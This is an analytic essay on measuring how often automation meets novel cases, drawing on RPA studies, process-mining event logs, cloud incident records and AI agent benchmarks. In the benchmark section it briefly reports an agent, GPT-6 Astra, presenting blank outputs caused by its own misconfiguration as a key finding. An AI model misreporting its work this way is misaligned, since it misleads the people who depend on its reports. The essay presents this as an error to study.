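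The qualifications soon disappeared. Future of Work Hub's *Get ready for robots*, a summary of the paper, opens by saying that 30 to 50 per cent of first projects fail, though it later repeats EY's original wording. Cox, in *RPA series*, a Computer Weekly article from the software company Enate, turned the remark into a prediction about "all initial RPA projects". By November 2019 EY itself was presenting the figure as research, writing in *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) that "an EY study reveals" it.

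A similar number now appears in academic work. Kraus and colleagues write that around 50% of projects fail, citing other researchers rather than EY.

Another consultancy, ISG, reports a different record. Its *Automation* says that none of the firm's own projects had ever failed, and that it had rescued numerous projects that began without it. Both ISG and EY sell help with robots, and both firms' statements can be true because they draw on different clients. EY's experience includes clients who failed alone and then called EY, but not those who started with ISG and succeeded.

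Even a careful survey of failed projects would not give an exception rate, because it would count projects, not cases. A company can cancel a robot that completes 99% of its cases if the savings are too small, or keep one that completes 60% while improving it, as the invoice company in Wornow's study did. Most of the ten causes of failure that EY lists are management problems, such as starting without a business case, underestimating training or forgetting to prepare the computers the robots will run on.

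Two of EY's causes do relate to exceptions. Companies choose processes that are too complex, or they try to automate too much of a process. EY suggests that a robot should at first do the least valuable 70% and leave the rest to people, because the remaining 30% often involves "convoluted exception handling" and can double the time a project takes. This is sensible advice, but a company that follows it deliberately leaves many exceptions to people, and its project still counts as a success, so the failure rate of projects can't be used to estimate how often exceptions occur.

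The advice also leaves unclear whether the 70% refers to cases or steps. If it refers to cases, the straight-through rate is 70%. If it refers to steps, the rate could be as low as zero, because every case might include a step that a person has to do.

### Coverage in order processing

The electronics manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied in the 1990s used *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The study reports the coverage of three of them, meaning the share of orders that each program processed correctly:

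| Program's task | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Working out how to fit the ordered components together | 98% |
| Choosing factories for midrange products | about 98% |
| Choosing factories for large products | 80% |

The company required a program to cover at least 95% of orders before it could go into use. Managers were unhappy that the program for large products reached only 80%, but the company put it into use anyway. Large products were complex and sold in small numbers, so many of the remaining orders may have been unique. Strong and Miller infer that the developers and order processors had weighed the costs, at least implicitly, and found it cheaper to have people handle those orders than to write and maintain rules for them.

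This is some of the best evidence in the office literature that rare kinds of cases limit automation. The programs for midrange and large products did the same job in the same company, but the one that handled complex, low-volume orders left ten times as many to people. The 20% figure doesn't measure how often orders were novel, because the company may have known about many of those orders and decided not to write rules for them.

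A combined rate could change with the mix of orders, even if the programs and the types of order they can handle stay the same. If 10% of orders are for large products, the two factory-choosing programs together cover 96.2% of orders. If that share grows to 30%, coverage falls to 92.6%, below the company's standard, even though no new types of order have appeared.

Coverage also differs from the straight-through rate. When the program that fitted components together couldn't find a valid arrangement, it showed the reason to a technician, who could complete the arrangement by hand or change the components. This escalation was well designed, but technicians also checked the program's output on other orders, and every order went through their department to have diagrams attached. The program covered 98% of orders, but none of them got through the whole process without a person. Strong and Miller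 give only one coverage figure for each program, so we can't tell whether coverage rose as the company added rules or fell as its products changed.

### Why the share sent to people is not the novelty rate

If software completes 90% of cases by itself, the other 10% are often ordinary cases that somebody decided not to trust to the software, so the 10% doesn't show how many cases were unusual.

The cost of errors can easily justify having employees check invoices that the software usually processes correctly. At the company in Wornow's study, a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose an error costs $10,000, and an employee's check costs $20 and catches every error. Checking is then worthwhile for any group of invoices in which the software gets more than 0.2% wrong. If the error rate is 0.5%, the company should check every invoice in the group, even though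 199 out of 200 are correct and all of them may be of kinds it has seen for years.

The same thing would happen in a medical laboratory whose software releases blood results automatically unless a value is outside limits set by its doctors. If a kidney patient's potassium is high every week, the software would hold the result every week. The case is familiar, but a mistake could be fatal. Likewise, if a public health insurer renews cover automatically whenever wage records confirm a person's income, self-employed people will have to keep filling in forms. Self-employment isn't novel, but the insurer doesn't have the records its rule requires.

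Whoever sets the limits can therefore raise or lower the straight-through rate without any change in the work. Suppose 200 of an office's 1,000 invoices differ from their purchase orders, by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $200. With a tolerance of $50, the software holds 150 invoices and the straight-through rate is 85%. With a tolerance of $100, it holds 100 and the rate is 90%. A manager who saw only the two rates might think the software could now handle more kinds of invoice.

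Silent failures can also hide novel cases. Suppose a robot copies the total from each invoice into a payment form, and its designers assumed that every invoice would be in dollars. When the first invoice in yen arrives, the total is still a number, so the robot enters it as dollars, pays the supplier far too much and logs the case as completed. Novel cases are especially likely to go undetected in this way because designers can't program a check for a problem they haven't thought of.

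These errors don't cancel out predictably. Tight limits send more familiar cases to staff, but they also catch some novel ones by accident. If an office loosens its limits to improve its straight-through rate, staff will see fewer familiar cases and may also miss more novel ones, and both effects make the rate look better.

### Exceptions that staff absorb

Before a company installs a robot, its employees handle exceptions as part of their normal work and don't necessarily record them. The manufacturer in Strong and Miller's study did keep some records, including a set covering about 1,000 orders that three employees had processed over six months and the exceptions found in them. But the company's written rules left out important parts of the work.

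Priority orders are the clearest example. The official policy was to treat all customers equally and process orders in the sequence they arrived. In practice, salespeople phoned to ask for special treatment, and the order processors decided whom to favour based on the customer, the value of the order and their experience with the salesperson. They knew from experience which customers were important but had no written list. A second policy contradicted the first by capping priority orders at 10% of the total.

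The computer systems followed the official version. A robot built from the same rules would process an important customer's urgent order in its normal turn and log it as a success. The company would find out only when the customer complained.

Sales staff also submitted incomplete orders to meet their targets, although company policy forbade it. The factory often accepted them because it wanted work and could start building a product without details such as the delivery address. Customers weren't supposed to change orders in the 30 days before delivery, but the company couldn't enforce this because customers could refuse the goods. The software blocked late changes anyway, so employees sometimes had to resubmit a revised order as if it were new, which would have inflated any count of new orders taken from the system.

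Strong and Miller cite similar workarounds from earlier research at other companies. In one, engineers had learned to enter incorrect values into a program to get correct results. An analyst reading that program's records would have seen normal inputs and good outputs, with no sign that anyone had intervened.

Such workarounds tend to last because once employees can get the work done, repairing the software becomes less urgent, and the people who maintain it may never hear about the problem. The exceptions that employees handle this way can be missing from the records. Employees may also keep checking for exceptions that no longer occur. Some of the order processors still made special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the errors had stopped.

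Experienced order processors handled one and a half times as many orders as novices, largely because they knew the exceptions. Novices had to search for information or ask colleagues when a complicated case came up.

A company that wants to automate such a job has to recover this knowledge first. The consultants whom Kraus and colleagues interviewed said that written descriptions of a process rarely exist at the start of a project, and that employees often cannot explain the process they carry out. One warned that a team may find out only during development that the steps make no sense. If the designers miss an exception that employees have quietly handled for years, it will be novel to the robot from its first day, even if it is common. This may partly explain why new robots do so much worse than old ones, and it would also fit the invoice robot's rapid improvement in its first six months.

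## Process variety in event logs and incident records

Companies mostly give software robots their more regular work, so the robots' records leave out much of what employees do. Event logs can cover the work of both, because the systems employees use also record when each step happens. Researchers have counted the distinct sequences of steps, called variants, in many logs. The number of variants that occur only once gives an estimate of how often a case will follow a new sequence. These estimates range from less than 0.1% to almost 100%, partly because the processes differ and partly because analysts can define a sequence in several ways.

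### From cases to variants

In this invented log, each line lists the steps that an office recorded for one invoice, in order of time.

| Invoice | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | receive, match, pay |
| 2 | receive, match, pay |
| 3 | receive, match, query, match, pay |
| 4 | receive, query, match, pay |
| 5 | receive, match, pay |

Invoices 1, 2 and 5 share a variant, and invoices 3 and 4 each have their own, so the five invoices produce three variants. Two of these variants occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the novelty rate is 2/5, or 40%. Five invoices are far too few for a useful estimate, but the calculation is the same for a large log.

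If the analyst ignores order and repetition, invoices 3 and 4 count as the same kind, because both consist of receiving, matching, querying and paying. Then no kind occurs only once, so the estimate falls from 40% to zero.

### Variants in real logs

The five real logs below differ greatly. Where the published totals don't include the number of one-off variants, the table gives the lowest number consistent with those totals.

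| Log | Cases | Variants | Share of variants seen once | Estimated novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 43% | 0.07% |
| Emergency department stays | 1,754 | 884 | at least 42% | at least 21% |
| Dutch loan applications, 2012 | 13,087 | 4,366 | at least 86% | at least 29% |
| Hospital sepsis care | 1,050 | 846 | at least 76% | at least 61% |
| Dutch municipal permits | 753 | 752 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

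The totals for fines and sepsis come from *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (2025). *Tailoring Machine Learning for Process Mining* (Ceravolo, Barbon Junior and colleagues, 2023) reports that 100 variants in the fines log occurred once, which gives about one new sequence per 1,500 fines.

In the sepsis log, a case is one patient's pathway through the hospital, according to the dataset's page, *Sepsis Cases*. The log's 1,050 cases follow 846 variants, or distinct sequences of events. At least 642 of these variants occurred only once, because with fewer, the variants that occurred two or more times would bring the total above 1,050 cases. The next sepsis patient is therefore at least 900 times as likely as the next fine to follow a new sequence.

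The same calculation works for the emergency department in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (Fasolino, 2026). The ten most common variants cover 373 stays, and the other 874 variants cover the remaining 1,381, so at least 367 variants occurred only once. In the permit log, one of several in *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024), two cases share a sequence and each of the other 751 has its own.

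Comparing two papers on the loan application log shows that 3,754 variants occurred only once. *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (Tama, Comuzzi and Ko, 2020) reports 13,087 cases and 4,366 variants in the full log. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) uses the same log after a filter has removed infrequent variants, which leaves 9,333 cases and 612 variants. The filter removed the same number of cases as variants, so each removed variant had only one case.

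The number of cases and the number of step types aren't enough to estimate novelty. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen et al., 2020) lists a purchasing log with 251,734 cases and 42 types of step, but a log with those totals could have almost any number of variants.

Much of the difference between the logs comes from case length. On average, a fine has three or four steps, a sepsis case has 14 and a permit case has 55. Each extra step gives a case another chance to differ from earlier cases. Even in a fixed order, 20 optional steps allow more than a million sequences.

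Even the fines would be hard to automate completely. Ceravolo and colleagues report that four variants cover more than 88% of them. Software that handled only those four would leave up to 18,000 fines to people. At most 100 of these would have a sequence that occurs only once in the log, so almost all the fines the software couldn't handle would follow sequences that occur repeatedly.

The fines also allow a rough check on how quickly new variants become rarer. Tama and colleagues used a sample of 10,000 fines with 44 variants. The other 140,370 fines added 187 more, or one new variant per 750 fines. By the end of the log, the Good–Turing estimate of the rate of new variants was half that. If variant frequencies follow a power law, halving the rate again would take about 3.4 times as many fines. Halving the rate for sepsis would take at least 18 times as many patients.

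Analysts often remove unusual cases before analyzing a log. The filter on the loan log discarded 29% of the applications. A frequency filter treats all one-off variants alike, so the remaining log probably contains none, and a novelty estimate from it would be zero. Fasolino removed 66 emergency stays, including 49 with fewer than four recorded events and 11 that lasted more than 48 hours. Such exclusions are reasonable for studying normal patient flow, but a company that wants to know how often unusual cases arise needs the uncleaned log.

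### How the definition of a variant changes the rate

The loan log's novelty rate falls more than two-hundredfold if the analyst counts only some of the steps. *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* uses a version with only the ten types of step that belong to the application itself, which leaves 17 variants among the same 13,087 cases. At most 16 of these variants can have occurred only once, so the novelty rate is at most 0.12%, compared with at least 29% for the full log. Rafiei and van der Aalst (2020) restrict a later loan log, from 2017, in the same way in *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining*, which leaves only 102 variants among 31,509 cases.

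Ignoring the order and repetition of steps also cuts the novelty rate in Fasolino's log, from at least 21% to at most 0.4%. Every stay includes arrival, triage and discharge. The only other steps are checking vital signs, dispensing medicine and reviewing the medicines a patient already takes. If an analyst records only whether each of these last three happened, there are at most eight kinds of stay, and at most seven of them can have occurred only once. Three of the ten most common variants in the log differ only in whether staff checked vital signs once, twice or three times.

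Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues found a similar result for sepsis in a study of privacy. They measured how many patients someone could single out by knowing which steps a patient went through, but not their order. Someone who knew every step and the patient's age could single out at most 9% of patients, while at least 61% of patients had a unique sequence. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a patient doesn't count as unique in the privacy study if another patient's longer record contains all the same steps.

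Analysts can also define variants more finely. *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (2021) defines them relative to a chosen set of attributes, so two cases with the same steps can count as different if, for example, different employees carried them out. In a log of 43,809 applications for European farm payments, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues found that 84.5% had a unique combination of payment, land area, number of parcels and other details. Few of these applications would have needed special treatment, since the same software can usually calculate payments for different farmers.

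The best definition depends on what the software has to do. A program that reminds nurses to check vital signs can treat the second and third checks alike. A program that checks whether patients received antibiotics before a blood test has to track the order of those two steps but can ignore most other steps.

### How complete a log is

A log is a sample of what a process can produce. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* compares methods for judging how much a log is missing, treating this as a version of the species problem. Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues (2024) have since built the approach into a program, described in *SpeciAL4PM*, that calculates two measures. *Completeness* is the number of kinds in the log divided by the estimated total number of kinds. *Coverage* is the estimated chance that the next observation belongs to a kind already in the log, so it equals one minus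 the novelty rate. The program also estimates how many more cases an analyst would need to collect to reach a chosen level of completeness.

Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) argue in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery* that whether a log is representative depends on the question the analyst wants to answer. The analyst decides what counts as a species, which can be a single step, a pair of consecutive steps or a whole variant.

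*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with nine recorded steps, A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Two of the five types of step occur once and two occur twice, so the Chao1 estimate of the total number of types is 5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 6, and the log is about 83% complete. The same steps contain seven types of consecutive pair, of which six occur once and one occurs twice. The Chao1 estimate for pairs is 7 + 6²/(2 × 1) = 25, so the log is only 28% complete for pairs.

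The two measures can differ widely when applied to whole variants. The fines log has 100 variants that occurred once and at most 131 that occurred twice, so the Chao1 estimate of missing variants is at least 38. Completeness is therefore at most 86%, even though coverage is 99.93%. The log may lack one variant in seven and still contain the sequence of nearly every future fine. Both measures are low for the sepsis log, where completeness is at most 46% and coverage is at most 39%.

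Completeness is hard to interpret for very varied logs. In the permit log, Chao1 estimates about 282,000 missing variants, but this figure depends on the single pair of cases that happened to match. A second matching pair would have halved it. Imenkamp and colleagues also note that the method requires a finite number of species. The number of variants may be infinite, because a patient can in principle have any number of vital-sign checks. Coverage is more useful for forecasting because it doesn't depend on how many extremely rare variants exist.

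### Drift

These estimates assume the process stays the same. When it changes, old variants disappear and new ones replace them. Researchers call this *concept drift*. Imenkamp and colleagues distinguish four forms. Sudden drift might follow a new tax rule, while recurring drift follows the seasons. Gradual drift starts in one part of an organisation and spreads, and incremental drift consists of many small changes. Ceravolo and colleagues point out that processes also change because people learn and equipment ages.

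Process drift can suddenly make a good estimate of the novelty rate useless. Suppose an office's log gives a novelty rate of 1.2%, and the office then adds a fraud check to every invoice. The first invoice after the change will follow a new sequence, and each old variant will count as new again the first time it appears with the check.

The old variants also stay in the log. Those that occurred only once can never recur, so the log may never reach 100% completeness. Their effect on the novelty estimate shrinks as the log grows. Twelve such variants add 1.2 percentage points to an estimate from 1,000 invoices but only 0.012 points to one from 100,000.

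An analyst can leave out obsolete variants by using only a recent window of the log, but a window that is too short misses rare variants. Imenkamp and colleagues' program uses the data to determine the length, keeping a window open until its estimated coverage reaches a threshold. The program sets the threshold near the point where further events begin to add little coverage, and lowers the threshold if coverage stops rising.

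They tested the program on artificial logs with known changes. When a process gradually became more complex, the average window grew from 9.3 events before the change to 11.3 during it and 13.3 afterwards. They also built models of the process from windows of the real sepsis log, and scored each model on how well it fitted the log without allowing too much behaviour that wasn't in it. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for fixed windows of 20 events. However, the 0.76 came from whichever of three definitions of a species did best on that log, and somebody using the method on a new process would not know in advance which one that was.

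These windows are also too short to show how often whole cases are novel. In the sepsis log, they averaged about 14.5 events, roughly as many as a single patient generates. The method can track which steps currently occur and in what order, but measuring how often new variants arise requires windows of hundreds or thousands of cases.

### New sequences and difficult cases

The main weakness of variant counts is that a new sequence may be easy to handle. Fasolino used a program to build a model of the emergency department from its log. In the model, triage, vital-sign checks and medication run in parallel, and staff can skip or repeat each of them. The model fits all 1,754 stays without deviation. This is weak evidence about future patients, because the program built the model from the same stays and the model also allows many sequences that never happened. Still, it shows that a few rules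 can produce all 884 variants. Software that followed such rules could handle a patient who was the first to have, for example, nine checks and two doses of medicine.

A difficult new case can also follow the usual sequence of steps. The robot that paid an invoice in yen as if it were in dollars would have logged the same steps as for any other invoice. The sepsis log has 39 data attributes, including test results, but a variant contains none of them, so a patient with a very unusual test result may have the same variant as a routine patient. A variant also omits the time between steps, such as the 13.7 hours that one patient in Fasolino's log waited between the last recorded activity and discharge.

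Logs can also miss what employees do. In Fasolino's log, every patient's triage is apparently recorded exactly one second after arrival, presumably because the hospital's software writes both entries together. Workarounds like those in Strong and Miller's study can also look like ordinary cases in a log.

Cases with unusual sequences are probably more likely to be hard, because people often add steps when something goes wrong. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations* uses a selection of 4,685 loan applications that average 35 events each, compared with 20 in the full log. The selection makes up 36% of the applications in the log and, if the paper defines variants as Tama and colleagues do, contains 87% of the variants. Long cases presumably take more work, but the log doesn't record which ones employees found difficult, so it can't show how strongly unusual sequences are linked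 to difficulty.

### Incident records

Engineers who run large online services classify incidents by cause, which makes their records more useful for forecasting. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Experienced engineers reviewed all 653 incidents and assigned each a root-cause category, such as a full disk or a malicious attack. Of these incidents, 163 (24.96%) had a new root-cause category.

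Neither the California driving reports nor the robot studies measured the share of serious breakdowns that came from something new. The driving data are consistent with any share from about 6% to 43%. The 25% figure is more direct, but it covers a single service and only problems that reached an engineer. If the service often recovers from familiar faults by itself, novelty's share of all breakdowns is lower than 25%.

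The chance that any given message causes a new kind of trouble is a different figure. The service delivers roughly 55 trillion messages a year, so 163 new causes amount to one per 336 billion messages.

The paper's examples suggest that "new" means the first incident in a category, since some categories described as new later recurred. If the engineers compared incidents only with others from the same year, the 25% overstates novelty at the end of that year, because the first incident counts as new automatically and repeats become more likely as the list of categories grows. On the same assumption, there were 163 categories in total. The paper lists ten that occurred more than once, so at most 153 occurred once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is new is then at most 23%, and could be much lower.

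Incidents also come in bursts. Among those that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. One category, caused by a network problem, produced 22 incidents in a week. Another produced 11 in 15 days, and a third six in a month. Counting each of these three bursts as one event would leave 617 events and raise the share with a new cause from 25% to 26.4%. The bursts help a team that wants to automate its response, because a fix for last week's problem has a good chance of being useful this week.

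Chen and colleagues built RCACopilot, a system that collects diagnostic data and asks a language model to match each incident to a similar past one. The model can also flag a novel incident by answering "Unseen incident". The system's accuracy score was 0.766 when every incident counted equally and 0.533 when every category counted equally. The gap suggests that it did worse on rare categories, although stronger models have since appeared.

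Classifying incidents by cause avoids some of the problems with variants. Incidents that trigger the same alert can have different causes, which can't be distinguished from a record of alerts alone. In one example, the alert was for failed connections to a server, and the cause was that the machine had run out of network ports.

The share of incidents with a new cause still depends on how the categories are chosen. One category, "CodeRegression", covers 15 incidents caused by bugs in the code. If each came from a different bug and the engineers had given every bug its own category, 177 incidents (27%) would have had a new cause. Although the category is familiar, Chen and colleagues note that such bugs can be hard to identify and fix, and that the automated procedure may have no remedy to suggest. In those cases it passes the diagnostic data to an engineer.

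## Agent benchmarks and their error analyses

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a method of scoring the results. Researchers can give an agent the same task again to see whether it always fails, or change one detail, such as the wording of a request, to see whether the result changes. They can't do this with an incident record, which describes a failure that happened once, in conditions nobody can fully recreate. Because researchers know what the result of each benchmark task should be, they can also count silent failures, which live records often miss.

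Benchmarks can measure how often agents fail on novel cases, but not how often those cases arise in real work, because the designers choose the cases. If they put a foreign currency on 20 of 100 test invoices, agents will see one on 20% of invoices, however rare that is in a real office.

### Three workplace benchmarks and their scores

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and uses software tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

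*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company and tests agents on 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and human resources. The agent has a web browser and access to the company's files, project tracker and chat system, where language models play its coworkers. Each task has several milestones, most of which a program can check.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents get the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The automation rate is the share of projects that the majority judges acceptable.

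Scores have risen so fast that the early ones are out of date. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks in 2024. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the retail tasks of the successor, τ²-bench, where customers can also use tools. That was still the top score on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) on August 20, 2026, although that page lists it under the original benchmark's name. The best result Xu and colleagues report, 30.3%, came from a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

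The Remote Labor Index has the clearest series. The middle rows below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's comparisons. The last column converts the percentages to numbers of projects.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
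| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The organisers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so developers can't have fixed the failures on most of them one at a time. Some of the gain came from larger budgets and better *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Even so, the rise from 6 to 99 successes on the same projects is further evidence that a general improvement can resolve many different cases at once.

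Some scores can't be converted into a failure rate. One version of GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from many professions, ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5, since succeeded by Opus 5.5, led that version with 1,861 points, more than 100 ahead of Claude Fable 5. By the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. But with that same lead, both models' work could be good enough to use nearly every time or hardly ever.

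### What the error analyses count

Xu and colleagues give examples of failures but don't report how often each cause occurred. One agent asked a simulated colleague whom to meet next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. On many tasks, an agent got stuck at a welcome pop-up on the file-sharing site because it never managed to click the "x" to close it.

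The pop-up looks most like a novel case, but only the first time it appeared. After that, it was a recurring fault, like the website updates that stopped the hospital's robot. The OpenHands scaffold, which reads pages as text, got stuck on the pop-up. The OWL scaffold, which looks at images of pages, had less trouble with it but got lost more often in complicated pages.

Agents also did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because companies keep such records private, so models have had fewer examples to learn from. If so, office work that is routine for a clerk can be unfamiliar to a model. But the office tasks also involved more scanned images, conversations and tedious forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

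Mazeika and colleagues do give shares. They grouped the written comments from roughly 400 evaluations and assigned each piece of work to one or more categories:

| Problem | Share of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Because the categories overlap, the share of work that was incomplete or had corrupted files is between 35.7% and 53.3%. Delivering a complete set of files that open is an ordinary part of any professional's job, so these problems suggest that agents often failed at ordinary tasks. These figures are for agents from 2025, and the mix of problems may be different for Fable 5.2, which completes about 16 times as many projects as the best of those agents.

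The categories describe what was wrong with the work but don't give the cause. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. It may have forgotten the requirement, stopped early or used a tool that could only make short clips. An unfamiliar file format could have caused some of the corrupted files. We therefore can't tell how much of each category's share came from novelty and how much came from errors on familiar steps.

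There is also some doubt about who should do the coding. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but almost none of it was. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

A more serious problem is that automated judges calibrated on older models can be too lenient with newer ones. The Center for AI Safety calibrated a judge on older models, where its acceptance rate matched that of human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. If both judged all 240 projects, it accepted 43 and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. An error analysis that relies on such a judge would miss many silent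 failures.

### Benchmarks built on written procedures

Tests based on companies' own manuals come closer to the work software robots do. *MANTRA* (2026) turns manuals into tasks with checks on each stage of the agent's work. Six models each ran 285 tasks five times, and the researchers assigned a failure category to each of the 10,895 failed checks, about 1.3 per run including successful runs. One mistake can fail several checks, so a category's share of failed checks can differ a lot from its share of failed tasks.

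Checking each stage of a task can reveal mistakes that don't affect the final result. For example, an agent might change a customer's booking before confirming who the customer is. If the customer turns out to be genuine, the database still ends up correct, so comparing databases won't reveal the mistake. *MANTRA* counts how often agents change records too early. The model Qwen3.6 never did so in the airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench family, which may explain why it did best there.

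Those airline and shop tasks were harder for all six models than the tasks from other manuals, even though they had shorter manuals and fewer tools. *MANTRA* attributes this to the tools being more complicated to use correctly. This suggests that an agent can have more trouble with routine use of a complicated tool than with a long list of rules.

*SOP-Maze* (2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks from 23 business situations and found three main kinds of failure: losing the way in a procedure ("route blindness"), mishandling what people said ("conversational fragility") and making calculation mistakes. The paper attributes these failures to noise in real procedures and the way their parts interact, rather than to a lack of any one skill. For example, a model that can calculate a delivery date and follow a refund rule may still fail when the refund depends on the date and the customer mentions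 the date only in passing. Such a case might be new only in how it combines familiar elements.

### Sorting causes into novel and familiar

Agent researchers usually sort failures by where they happen. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) separates system errors, such as a tool call with a missing argument, from errors in the task itself. Fixed rules extract the system errors from the logs, and a language model compares what the agent said it would do with the call it made. For task errors, a language model judges the work with guidance from people. *SHIELDA* (2025), which reviews 60 papers, separates planning failures from execution failures. It excludes papers on hardware crashes and network faults, so its scheme doesn't cover failures such as a payments database going down.

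Neither distinction separates novel cases from familiar ones. An agent may leave out an argument because the tool is new to it, or because it slipped with a tool it had used correctly a minute before. The table below sorts some of the documented failures by their most likely type.

| Failure | Example | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected obstacle | A pop-up covers the file-sharing site | Novel when it first appears |
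| Missing information | The agent can't find the right person to ask | Could be either |
| Unfamiliar standard | The agent has to infer a house style from examples | Could be either |
| Lost context | A browsing agent doesn't pick up where it left off | Familiar step |
| Wrong tool call | The agent leaves out a required argument | Familiar step |
| Stopping early | The agent never contacts the colleague it was told to meet | Familiar step |
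| Acting too early | The agent changes a record before it should | Familiar step |

Missing information is hard to classify as novel or routine because it can be an everyday event. Conflicting rules can also be routine, as with the policies on priority orders at the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, although that conflict would be new to an agent that had only the written rules.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on work that the authors' research organisation does regularly. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The house-style example comes from these tests, in which Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphics.

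GPT-6 Astra made a more familiar mistake when it ran a pilot experiment. It set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models. The task was not unusual, but a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion. Hong, Burnham and Bye say a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task, so the 65% average doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable.

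### Consistency and pass^k

Repeating a task helps to separate these causes even when nobody has classified the failures by cause. If an agent completes a task on some attempts and fails on others, as Schulz and colleagues' agent did, the task can't be entirely beyond its abilities.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent has run a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate for that task is

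C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, it is 56/120, or 47%. The benchmark's pass^*k* is the average over its tasks. A different measure with a similar name, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

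*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports 63 runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks. The model succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, one task failed all three times, and the other two failures were on either the same task or different tasks. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, is 90% (19 tasks) if they were on the same task and 86% (18 tasks) if they were on different ones.

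| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 95% |
| Success on a single run | 92% |
| Success on all three runs (pass^3) | 86% or 90% |

If every run had had the same independent 92% chance of success, pass^3 would have been only 78%, so the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Two of the five failures came from tasks the agent could do, so at most three could have come from a task it couldn't do. Even those three may have had a familiar cause or happened by chance.

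This difference matters when a company decides which tasks to give an agent. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, and the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%. If the company can recognise the tasks the first agent fails in advance, it could send them to employees. It would have to check all of the second agent's work.

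In 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the τ-bench shop tasks (the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts) was below 25%, though that figure is now old. Princeton HAL has paused adding new models to its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* already scores agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, as well as accuracy, for a subset of the airline tasks.

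### Easy questions, repeated and varied

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repetition with small changes to the task. Most people find its 544 questions easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and close variants.

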